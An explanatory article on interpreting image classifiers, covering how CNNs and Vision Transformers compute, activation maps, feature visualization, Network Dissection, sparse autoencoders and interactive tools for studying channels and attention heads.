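# Seeing inside image models: layer activations, Grad-CAM heatmaps and attention-based explanations for CNNs and Transformers

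## How a CNN and a Transformer turn an image into a prediction

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps called layers. Training on example pictures sets the constants in these steps, called weights. Each layer works on the previous layer's output. The number that a single unit outputs for a given image is its activation, and a mid-sized network produces millions of activations per image.

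Nobody can read millions of numbers directly, so researchers turn them into pictures. For example, they colour the parts of a photograph where some unit responded strongly, or the parts that raised the score for "tabby cat". This coloured overlay is called a heatmap. People use heatmaps to check, among other things, whether a classifier relies on the animal or on the grass behind it.

What a heatmap can show depends on the network's design, and two designs are widely used. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image, while Vision Transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence. Neither has replaced the other. *DINOv3* (2025), a family of pretrained vision models, includes both kinds, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, evaluates both.

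### The path through a CNN

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. A typical CNN is ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 for each of three colours, or 147 in total. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get one activation. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until the activations fill a 112 by 112 grid, which is the filter's feature map for this image. A channel is the filter's output in general, across all positions and images. Because the weights stay the same as the filter moves, a filter that responds to a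 vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. Max pooling then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which reduces the grid from 112 to 56 cells a side. Later layers repeat the pattern with filters that take all the previous layer's channels as input. The grid shrinks to 28, then 14, and finally 7 cells a side, while the number of channels grows to 2,048.

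Kaiming He and colleagues added the residual connection. A block of layers computes a function F(x) of its input x, and the network passes on F(x) + x, so the block only has to compute a correction to its input. This made deep networks easier to train. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0%. Transformers also use residual connections, which affect where information is located inside them.

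To turn the final 7 by 7 grid into a prediction, the network first replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with its mean, a step called average pooling. For each class, the last layer multiplies these means by that class's weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. The total is the class's raw score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. With only two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 15 and 13 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A class's probability can therefore rise just because another class's logit fell, which is one reason to explain logits instead of probabilities.

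### The path through a Vision Transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as they could. ViT-B/16, the most commonly used version according to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), cuts the 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

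A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The network then adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token, because the token wouldn't otherwise record where its patch came from. It also puts a CLS (for "class") token at the front, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network.

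Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. It works as follows.

1. Three learned matrices produce three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. In ViT-B/16 each has 64 entries.
2. To update a given token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, itself included, and divides by the square root of 64.
3. Softmax turns the 197 results into positive weights that sum to 1.
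4. The network multiplies every token's value by its weight and adds them all up.

If there were only three tokens, with results of 2, 1 and 0 at step 2, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the mixture would come from the first token's value. When researchers say that one token "attends to" another, they mean only that the weight is large.

Each block runs 12 of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and produces a 197 by 197 table of weights. One row of this table is an attention map, which shows how much one token draws on each of the others. The network joins the outputs of the 12 heads, converts them back to 768 numbers per token and adds these to the token's previous values through a residual connection. The small network then processes each token separately, with a second residual addition. After the last block,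 the classifier computes the logits from the CLS token alone.

The CLS token is a convention from text models. Some ViTs instead average the patch tokens, as a CNN averages its last grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well with a suitable learning rate.

### Where location survives

In a CNN, each activation corresponds to a position on the image until the final averaging. ResNet-50's last grid has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels, so the top-left cell of every feature map corresponds to the top-left corner of the photograph. Pixels outside that square can also influence the cell. The input pixels that can influence a unit are called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* that the field of a cell in ResNet-50's last layer is 483 pixels across, more than twice the width of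 the image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre of the field in a bell curve, and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. So a CNN cell mostly reflects its own neighbourhood, with some influence from further away.

Attention has no such built-in neighbourhood. Any patch can draw on any other from the first block onwards, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weights over most of the image. Much of the dispute about heatmaps for Transformers stems from this structural difference. One can always arrange the 196 patch tokens back into a 14 by 14 grid, but Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this is done for display and does not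 imply that the network itself represents the image spatially. Whether a token still describes its own patch after several rounds of mixing has to be measured.

In measurements, ViTs preserve spatial location better than their architecture suggests. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu et al. (2021) compared tokens from the final block with the input patches at every position. Tokens from the interior of the image most resembled the patch at their own position, whereas cells in a ResNet's last grid resembled patches across a broad spread of positions. Raghu et al. attributed the ViT result largely to the residual connections, which add each token to the output of attention. Localisation was clearly weaker in a ViT they trained with average pooling instead of a CLS token.

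In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) agree with Raghu and colleagues about every layer except the last. They took a ViT-B/16 that classified 84.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and, without retraining, fed its classifier single patch tokens instead of the CLS token. Accuracy averaged 75.8% across patches. If a token contained information only about its own patch of sky, the classifier could not use it to identify an animal elsewhere in the picture, so they conclude that the last layer spreads roughly the same information over all tokens. Raghu and colleagues found the opposite in a ViT-B/32, where individual patch tokens from high layers classified poorly. The two teams used different models and different classifiers, so the safest reading is that tokens lose location information at a depth that varies from one ViT to another.

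*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes "rogue tokens" on nearly uniform regions, which carry information about the class of the whole image instead of their own content. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) attributes this to training on whole-image labels, which contain no information about location. A bright patch of empty background in a ViT visualization may therefore hold information from elsewhere in the image.

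*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents Swin, a network that combines features of the two designs. It starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, which make a grid of 56 by 56, or 3,136 tokens. Attention among all of them would need nearly 10 million weights per head, so Swin limits attention to windows of 7 by 7 tokens, which reduces the number to about 154,000. In every second block the windows shift by three tokens so that information can cross the previous window borders. Between stages the network merges each 2 by 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one, so the grid shrinks from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 tokens a side, as in ResNet-50. The network also ends like ResNet-50, with average pooling and a linear classifier, and has no CLS token.

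Swin therefore computes like a Transformer, but its layout is close to a CNN's. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, use it to separate these two properties. They argue that a network is suitable for Grad-CAM because it ends in a spatial grid, not because it contains convolutions. Grad-CAM is a widely used heatmap method that weights feature maps by their gradients.

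### Gradients, and three questions a picture can answer

The gradient of a score with respect to an earlier number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. Suppose a toy network's logit for "dog" is 3a − b, where a and b are activations. For a photograph with a = 2 and b = 5, the logit is 1. Raising a to 2.1 raises the logit to 1.3, so the gradient with respect to a is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Raising b to 5.1 instead lowers the logit to 0.9, so the gradient with respect to b is −1. In a real network, the gradients differ from image to image and hold only for small changes, because steps such as the ReLU make the relationship nonlinear. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient of one logit with respect to every activation in a single backward pass.

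In the toy network, b is the more active of the two, but it lowers the "dog" score. A picture of what is active can therefore differ completely from a picture of what raised a score, so it helps to know which one you are looking at.

An activation map shows where in an image a feature is active. In an example from Ghiasi and colleagues, one feature in the fifth layer of their ViT seems to respond to gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, its activation map is bright over the gravel and dark over the lizard. The map would be the same whichever class we wanted to explain, and it doesn't show whether the gravel raised or lowered any class's score.

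An attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to one chosen logit. Attributions are usually computed from gradients. A good attribution should be class-discriminative, meaning that if a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" differs from the heatmap for "dog".

Gradients and tests that remove part of the image can give different results without either being wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change. Suppose a logit equals 5 times the larger of two activations, a = 2 and b = 1.9, perhaps because the photograph contains two dogs. The logit is 10. The gradient is 5 for a and zero for b, so a gradient-based attribution assigns the whole logit to a. Yet setting a to zero only lowers the logit to 9.5, because b is then the larger activation.

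Removing pixels also requires choosing what to replace them with. Jia and colleagues ranked families of networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers by how well their heatmaps picked out the pixels that mattered. The ranking reversed when they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can match a viewer's expectations and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a heatmap mostly means how well it matches what they expect to see. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed.

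Their example is an invented heatmap for a system that answers questions about text. The heatmap highlights random content words when the system's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words convincing and the highlighted punctuation odd, so they trust the right answers more and perform better at their task. The heatmap is useful and often plausible, but by design it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Similarly, an image classifier could recognise ducks by the water around them while a separate program produces a heatmap that outlines the bird. Most viewers would approve of that heatmap, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on water, which is the fault they were looking for.

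Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This also rules out comparing a heatmap with a box that someone drew around the object, because the box records what the model should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

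There is still no settled way to measure that degree. We can't inspect the model's process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, such as removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations for text models, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

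## What a layer's activations show

Researchers use three kinds of picture to study a channel. A feature map shows where the channel is active in one photograph. The channel's top images are the photographs in a collection that activate it most. A feature visualization is a synthetic image whose pixels an optimiser has adjusted until the channel responds strongly. None of the three depends on which class we want to explain.

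### Feature maps

To draw a feature map, software runs the image through the network once and saves the chosen layer's output. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this with forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer runs and copy its output without changing the network. The software then selects one channel, draws its grid in shades of grey and enlarges it to the size of the image.

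Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, drew whole layers in this way. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, the CNN that set the ImageNet record in 2012. They drew each of the 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer as a small picture of 13 by 13 cells. Channel 151 responded to human, cat and lion faces, even when scale, pose or lighting changed. ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs contain them. The researchers think the network learned to recognise faces because a face is useful partial evidence for other classes.

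Their software also worked on live webcam video, so a user could test a guess about a channel by moving objects in front of the camera. The face channel was stable under such changes, but the last three layers were not. When no ImageNet class was in view, camera noise alone noticeably changed the class probabilities.

A feature map is coarser than it looks. When a map 13 cells wide is stretched over an image 227 pixels wide, each cell fills about 17 pixels of width, and smoothing adds contours the network never computed. Brightness can also mislead. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, a map that peaks at 0.2 looks as bright as one that peaks at 20.

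The equivalent picture for a ViT is a 14 by 14 grid showing the value of the same entry in each of the 196 patch tokens. Its cells are harder to interpret, because a patch token in a late layer may carry information from elsewhere in the image.

### Top images

One feature map rarely shows what a channel responds to in general. If the map has a bright spot on a dog's head, the channel could be responding to dogs, fur, eyes or round shapes. To narrow this down, researchers usually run many photographs through the network, rank them by the channel's highest activation and look at the top few.

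*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows the nine image patches that most strongly activate each of a selection of channels in a CNN similar to AlexNet. It pairs each patch with a picture showing which structures in the patch caused the activation.

1. Set every activation in the layer to zero except the one under study.
2. Undo the max pooling approximately, by putting each value back at the position where the network had found the maximum.
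3. Set negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which gives an estimate of the activity in the layer below.
5. Repeat until the calculation reaches the pixels.

In one case the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test photographs. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction.

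Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responds to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh patterns and text. Channels in the fourth layer are more specific to classes, for example dog faces and birds' legs, while the fifth responds to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses. The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer barely covered detail between fine and coarse, and that its large filter steps caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the first filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and the step from 4 pixels to 2, and classification improved.

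A channel's top images show only its strongest responses, so they can suggest that it detects a narrower range of things than it does. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images were all of dog faces, but which also responded to flowers on a blanket when they were shown to the network through a webcam.

### Feature visualization

A synthetic image can show what activates a channel without depending on the images in a collection. Yosinski and colleagues credit the idea to 2009 work by Erhan and others. The method starts from an initial image, often random noise, and computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel. It then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this process many times. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

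Without constraints, the result is usually noise that activates the channel strongly and means nothing to a viewer. The method therefore needs regularisation, a preference for images that look more natural. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as finding the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images. In practice, they alternate between a gradient step and a small correction r:

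x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.05. The gradient step raises the pixel to 0.50, and a correction that shrinks all values by 1% then lowers it to 0.495. This shrinking stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Yosinski and colleagues also blurred the image at intervals to suppress fine noise, and removed pixels that contributed little.

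*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the choice of regularisation as a trade-off. Blurring removes noise but also weakens real edges. Researchers can instead shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third option is to restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

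The same procedure works for other targets. Maximising one activation at one position gives a picture for a single unit, while maximising a channel over all positions usually fills the image with repeated patterns. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising a class's logit gives better pictures than maximising its probability, perhaps because the probability also rises when other classes' logits fall.

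Optimisation normally produces one extreme example, which can mislead as much as nine top images can. One channel's synthetic picture showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, adding a term that penalised similarity among them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the channel supported this reading, and they included a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) also produces varied pictures, by starting the optimisation from different kinds of training image.

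### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

People who understand a channel from such pictures should be able to predict how it will respond to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 with InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more.

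Participants chose correctly about eight times in ten with synthetic reference images and about nine times in ten with natural photographs, compared with five in ten for guessing. Feature visualizations therefore give some information about a unit, but in this test top images from a dataset gave more. The two photographs participants chose between came from the extremes of the unit's range, so success does not show that people could predict moderate activations.

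In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine vision models, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Despite gains in accuracy and training data, none of the newer models had individual units that were easier to interpret by this measure than those of GoogLeNet, a design from 2014.

Geirhos and colleagues raised a deeper problem the same year by modifying networks so that the feature visualizations showed pictures the researchers had chosen, while behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. This works because a network can process synthetic images along different internal paths from natural ones. They also found signs of such a difference in unmodified networks. A feature visualization is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a channel and checked against photographs, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur.

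### Network Dissection

Looking at pictures one by one is slow, and viewers may disagree about what they see. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling with a method called Network Dissection. It uses photographs labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, and most of these labels are marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method works as follows.

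1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the channel's activation at every position. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its photograph and keep only the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie both in this area and in the area with the concept's label. Divide by the number of pixels that lie in at least one of the two areas. The result, summed over the whole collection, is the intersection over union (IoU).
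4. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

Suppose a channel's area covers 3,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 5,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 7,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 7,000, or 0.14. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the channel counts as a lamp detector. The cut-off is lenient, since two areas of the same size reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. A label like "lamp detector" means that lamps are the channel's best match in the collection, but the channel may still miss some lamps or respond to other things.

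A layer's score is the number of its channels that receive a label, or the number of different concepts among those labels. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the early layers, while detectors for objects and parts become common in the later ones. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus had seen by eye. The score depends on the list of concepts, so a channel that responds to something nobody labelled counts as uninterpretable, however clear its top images are.

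Network Dissection also offers evidence on whether single channels are the right thing to study. A layer's activations at one position form a vector, and each channel is one direction in that space. Earlier work by Szegedy and others had found random directions, which mix all the channels, about as meaningful as individual channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that single channels matched concepts more often than random directions did. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than channels do.

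### How layers differ between CNNs and ViTs

Other methods compare whole layers. Raghu and colleagues passed the same photographs through ViTs and ResNets and recorded, for each layer, how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs. Two layers count as alike if their activations are similar for the same pairs, even if the layers have different numbers of channels. By this measure, layers throughout a ViT resemble one another, partly because of its residual connections, while a ResNet's early and late layers differ much more clearly.

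Similar layers can still contain different features. Ghiasi and colleagues applied feature visualization to ViTs and found roughly the same progression as in CNNs, from simple patterns and textures in early layers to recognisable objects in late ones. The method produced clear pictures for units inside the feed-forward networks, but not for the entries of queries, keys and values. A model's features depend on its training as well as its architecture. In CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found units that respond to images with a common meaning rather than a common appearance.

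Athreya and Rosen examine how a layer separates classes. They treat each image's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions and link any two points closer than a chosen distance. As this distance grows, single points join into clusters and clusters merge. If images of the same class join early and different classes merge late, the layer separates the classes well. The calculation needs only activation vectors, so it works for both CNNs and ViTs. It shows how images group together, but not which features are responsible or where they appear in an image.

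### A bright channel can be irrelevant

A strong activation may not affect the prediction. In the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, each channel adds its mean activation times its weight for a class to that class's logit. A channel with a mean activation of 10 and a weight of 0 adds nothing, while one with a mean of 1 and a weight of 2 adds 2, even though the first looks ten times as bright in a picture of the activations.

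Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest channel in a layer can respond to something other than what the prediction depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork. But when they slid a grey square over the image, the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the prediction depended on a dog.

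A channel with a negative weight lowers the logit when it responds and leaves it unchanged when it is inactive. Its inactivity can therefore be part of the reason for a high score, even though its feature map is dark. In earlier layers, there is no single weight to look up because each channel feeds many filters and affects the logit along many paths. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate this influence.

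### Channels that respond to several things

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A bright spot on its feature map could indicate any of them.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept its own combination of channels. Suppose a layer has only two channels, and a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a tree (0, 1) and a car (0.8, 0.6). The first channel responds to both cats and cars, but the pair of values distinguishes them. Some activations are still ambiguous. For example, (1, 0.75) could come from a car at 1.25 times the usual strength, or from a cat and a tree together. Superposition therefore works well only if few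 concepts occur at the same time.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata rejects this explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped find the standard example, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog units so that later units could recover it. On re-examination, no later unit used that combination. Cammarata instead attributes the mixed units in the late layers to faults in the architecture, and says weak tools made them look more mixed than they were.

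Cammarata then trained versions of the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, units in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

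If this holds up, users of such networks could study the channels directly. The essay presents itself as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as a single concept. Older models such as the original InceptionV1 also still have mixed units, whatever caused them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate such mixtures. Its encoder turns an activation vector from the network under study into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors while keeping the list sparse. Each entry in the list has its own direction in activation space, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept.

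In the two-channel example, an autoencoder could learn the three directions for cat, tree and car. It could then rebuild the activations (1, 0.75) exactly with one entry, 1.25 times "car", or with two, 1 times "cat" plus 0.75 times "tree". Sparsity favours the single entry, which is right for a photograph of a car but wrong for one of a cat beside a tree. The separation therefore relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at once.

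In 2025, Pach and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP and other models that connect images with language. The images that activated one autoencoder entry resembled each other more than those that activated one of the model's own units. Changing entries also changed the output of a chatbot that received CLIP's image features. The same year, Fel and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on nearly the same data could learn very different sets of concepts. They reduced this problem by forcing each concept's direction to stay close to real activations.

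### A concept model for image patches

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use a sparse autoencoder to build a vision model that people can inspect. The team, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, presented it in September 2026 (idw press release, *When AI reveals what it sees*, 2026). The model starts from a CLIP ViT-B/16. An added layer smooths the patch tokens so that patches with similar content get similar vectors. The autoencoder then describes each patch using 8,192 concepts, about 12 of which are active. One concept's values across all the patches form a heatmap, much like a feature map.

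The training objective requires the first part of the list to rebuild the whole vector without the rest, and requires the same of successively longer parts. This pushes general concepts towards the front and leaves details to later entries.

Wittenmayer and colleagues find relationships between concepts by measuring how often the concepts occur in the same patches. They add up the activation of concept j over all patches where concept i is also active, and divide by j's total activation. If "turtle shell" has a total activation of 100, and 90 of that comes from patches where "turtle" is also active, the result is 0.9. If the result is above a set threshold, "turtle" becomes the parent of "turtle shell". Working with patches avoids some false links, such as one between a cow and a field, which often appear in the same photograph but less often in the same patch.

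The method names concepts using CLIP's text encoder. For a broad concept, it picks the word whose text vector is closest in direction to the concept's. For a narrower concept, it first adds the directions of the parent concepts, because the narrower concept's own direction may encode only what distinguishes it from its parents.

The researchers showed each of about 1,000 concepts to five raters, using the concept's top images and the regions where it was active. Raters judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of ratings were at least "somewhat consistent". On two datasets with human labels, the best IoU between a concept's active area and a labelled region averaged about 0.44. That is far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, but the two figures come from different procedures and are not strictly comparable.

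Making the features readable reduced accuracy little, if at all. A linear classifier using the concepts identified 78.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.2% for one using CLIP's ordinary features. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the concept version did slightly better, at 55.4% compared with 55.1%. At dividing images into labelled regions, the model with the concept layer scored an average of 41.3 out of 100, compared with 41.4 without it.

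The linear classifier also solves the problem of bright but irrelevant channels. Each concept contributes its pooled activation times its weight for the class, so a strongly active concept with zero weight contributes nothing. Wittenmayer and colleagues also removed "cake" from the representation they gave to a captioning model, and the caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink.

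However, these explanations apply to the new model, not the original CLIP. The smoothing layer changes the patch tokens before the autoencoder receives them, and the concepts leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The number of concepts is also a choice. Doubling it from about 8,000 to 16,000 left ImageNet accuracy at 78.6% in a comparison with another version of CLIP, but lowered a measure of concept consistency from 0.465 to 0.418.

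### Testing the cleaner features

Concepts that look clean need to be checked as carefully as other pictures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests an autoencoder's concepts against human labels, as Network Dissection did for channels. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) challenges the assumption that concepts occur independently. In photographs, concepts often occur together, as wheels and cars do, and an autoencoder may then split one visual concept over several entries.

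Explaining a network completely is a far larger goal than listing its readable features. Anthropic's interpretability team long made this its main aim, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it has proved difficult. The team now puts more weight on near-term safety research, citing needs such as monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. An autoencoder with thousands of entries can produce similar chance findings, since the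 top images for some entries will look alike by accident. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the untrained copy's concepts look equally convincing, the pictures are not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

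## Interactive tools for exploring layers, channels and attention heads

ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, so 1,000 photographs produce about two million feature maps from that layer alone. Visual analytics is a way to explore collections too large to look through. Software computes summaries and draws them in several linked views, so that selecting a photograph in one view highlights it in the others. A person uses these views to form and check hypotheses about the network.

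A static heatmap covers one photograph and usually one class. If it is bright over a fence, the viewer can't tell whether the network relies on fences in general, or which part of the network responded to this one. An interactive tool lets the viewer look for the same pattern in other photographs and trace it to a layer, channel or attention head. Some tools also let the viewer switch that part off and see whether the prediction changes.

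### Comparing classes by their channels

Summit (Hohman et al., 2019) is a well-known interactive tool for CNNs that summarises which channels each class activates and draws the pathways they form through the layers. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) describes a newer tool for studying class separability, which is how distinct a layer's activations are for different classes.

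ChannelExplorer first reduces each feature map to one number. By default, it takes the absolute value of every activation, discards those below an automatically chosen threshold and adds up the rest. Without absolute values, positive and negative responses could cancel out. Activations of 3, −3, 0 and 0 would add up to zero, even though the channel responds strongly in two places.

The default summary uses activations from before the ReLU, so a strongly negative value counts as a strong response even though the ReLU then sets it to zero. In InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, about 19% of channels contained negative values. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that summarizing activations from before or after the ReLU produced similar pictures. Both summaries discard location, so a channel gets the same number whether it responds to the animal or to the grass.

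Each photograph is now a list of numbers, one per channel, which the tool displays in three ways.

- **Scatterplot:** Each photograph is a point, and photographs with similar lists should lie close together. The default method for arranging them is t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours near each other in two dimensions.
- **Similarity matrix:** For two photographs, the tool takes the most active channels of each and calculates the IoU of the two sets, as Network Dissection does for areas. If each has 100 top channels and they share 50, the similarity is 50 / 150, or 0.33.
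- **Channel table:** Each row is a channel and each column a photograph, grouped by class. A channel that responds to every tiger shark and little else appears as a stripe across the tiger shark columns.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues use "confusion" to mean overlap between the activations of different classes at a given layer. This differs from misclassification because two classes can share most of their active channels in an early layer, where channels respond to edges and textures, and still separate in later layers.

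The tool also groups the most similar classes into a hierarchy for each layer. For 50 ImageNet classes, the hierarchy at InceptionV3's last convolutional layer contained groups of fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects. Images within single classes also split into clusters. Photographs labelled "ox" formed one cluster mostly of muskoxen and another of bulls, while photographs of bison split into cold and hot surroundings. The bison result suggests that this layer encodes the background as well as the animal.

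### From a dataset to mislabelled photographs

In one case study, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues used these views to find errors in ImageNet's labels.

1. **Dataset:** They selected the class "tiger cat" and loaded 50 of its photographs. The hierarchy showed two subgroups within the class.
2. **Layer:** They compared scatterplots of successive layers. In the last three convolutional stages, a small group of photographs consistently stood apart from the rest.
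3. **Image:** They opened the photographs in the small group and found tigers, which have their own ImageNet class.
4. **Channel:** The channel table showed different stripes for the two groups, so some channels responded to the cats and not the tigers, or the reverse.

The third step makes the finding convincing because anyone can recognise a tiger without trusting the scatterplot. The gap alone could have had another explanation, since the oxen also formed two clusters and their label was correct, though broad.

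The channel table can also suggest which channels matter little. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by how much their responses differed between classes. Some of the lowest-ranked channels responded to the image's border regardless of what the image showed. Removing up to 74% of the layer's channels lowered mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, only from 0.500 to 0.498. The network evidently works nearly as well without many of these channels, but judging how much the ranking helped would require a comparison with removing randomly chosen channels.

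### Switching off attention heads

ChannelExplorer works best on layers with an image-like grid, and its developers have not yet adapted it to Transformers. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for studying the 144 attention heads of a 12-layer ViT.

To measure a head's importance, the software removes the head's output by setting its attention weights to zero, then runs the image again. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the head's importance for that image is 0.5. A negative value means the correct class gets a higher probability without the head.

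A value near zero doesn't prove that a head does nothing, because another head may do the same job. For example, one head in the second layer makes each patch attend to the patch above it, but removing it barely changes the predictions because a head in the third layer does much the same. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how much removing a head changes the output of its own layer, before later heads can compensate. By this measure, the second-layer head is consistently important across images.

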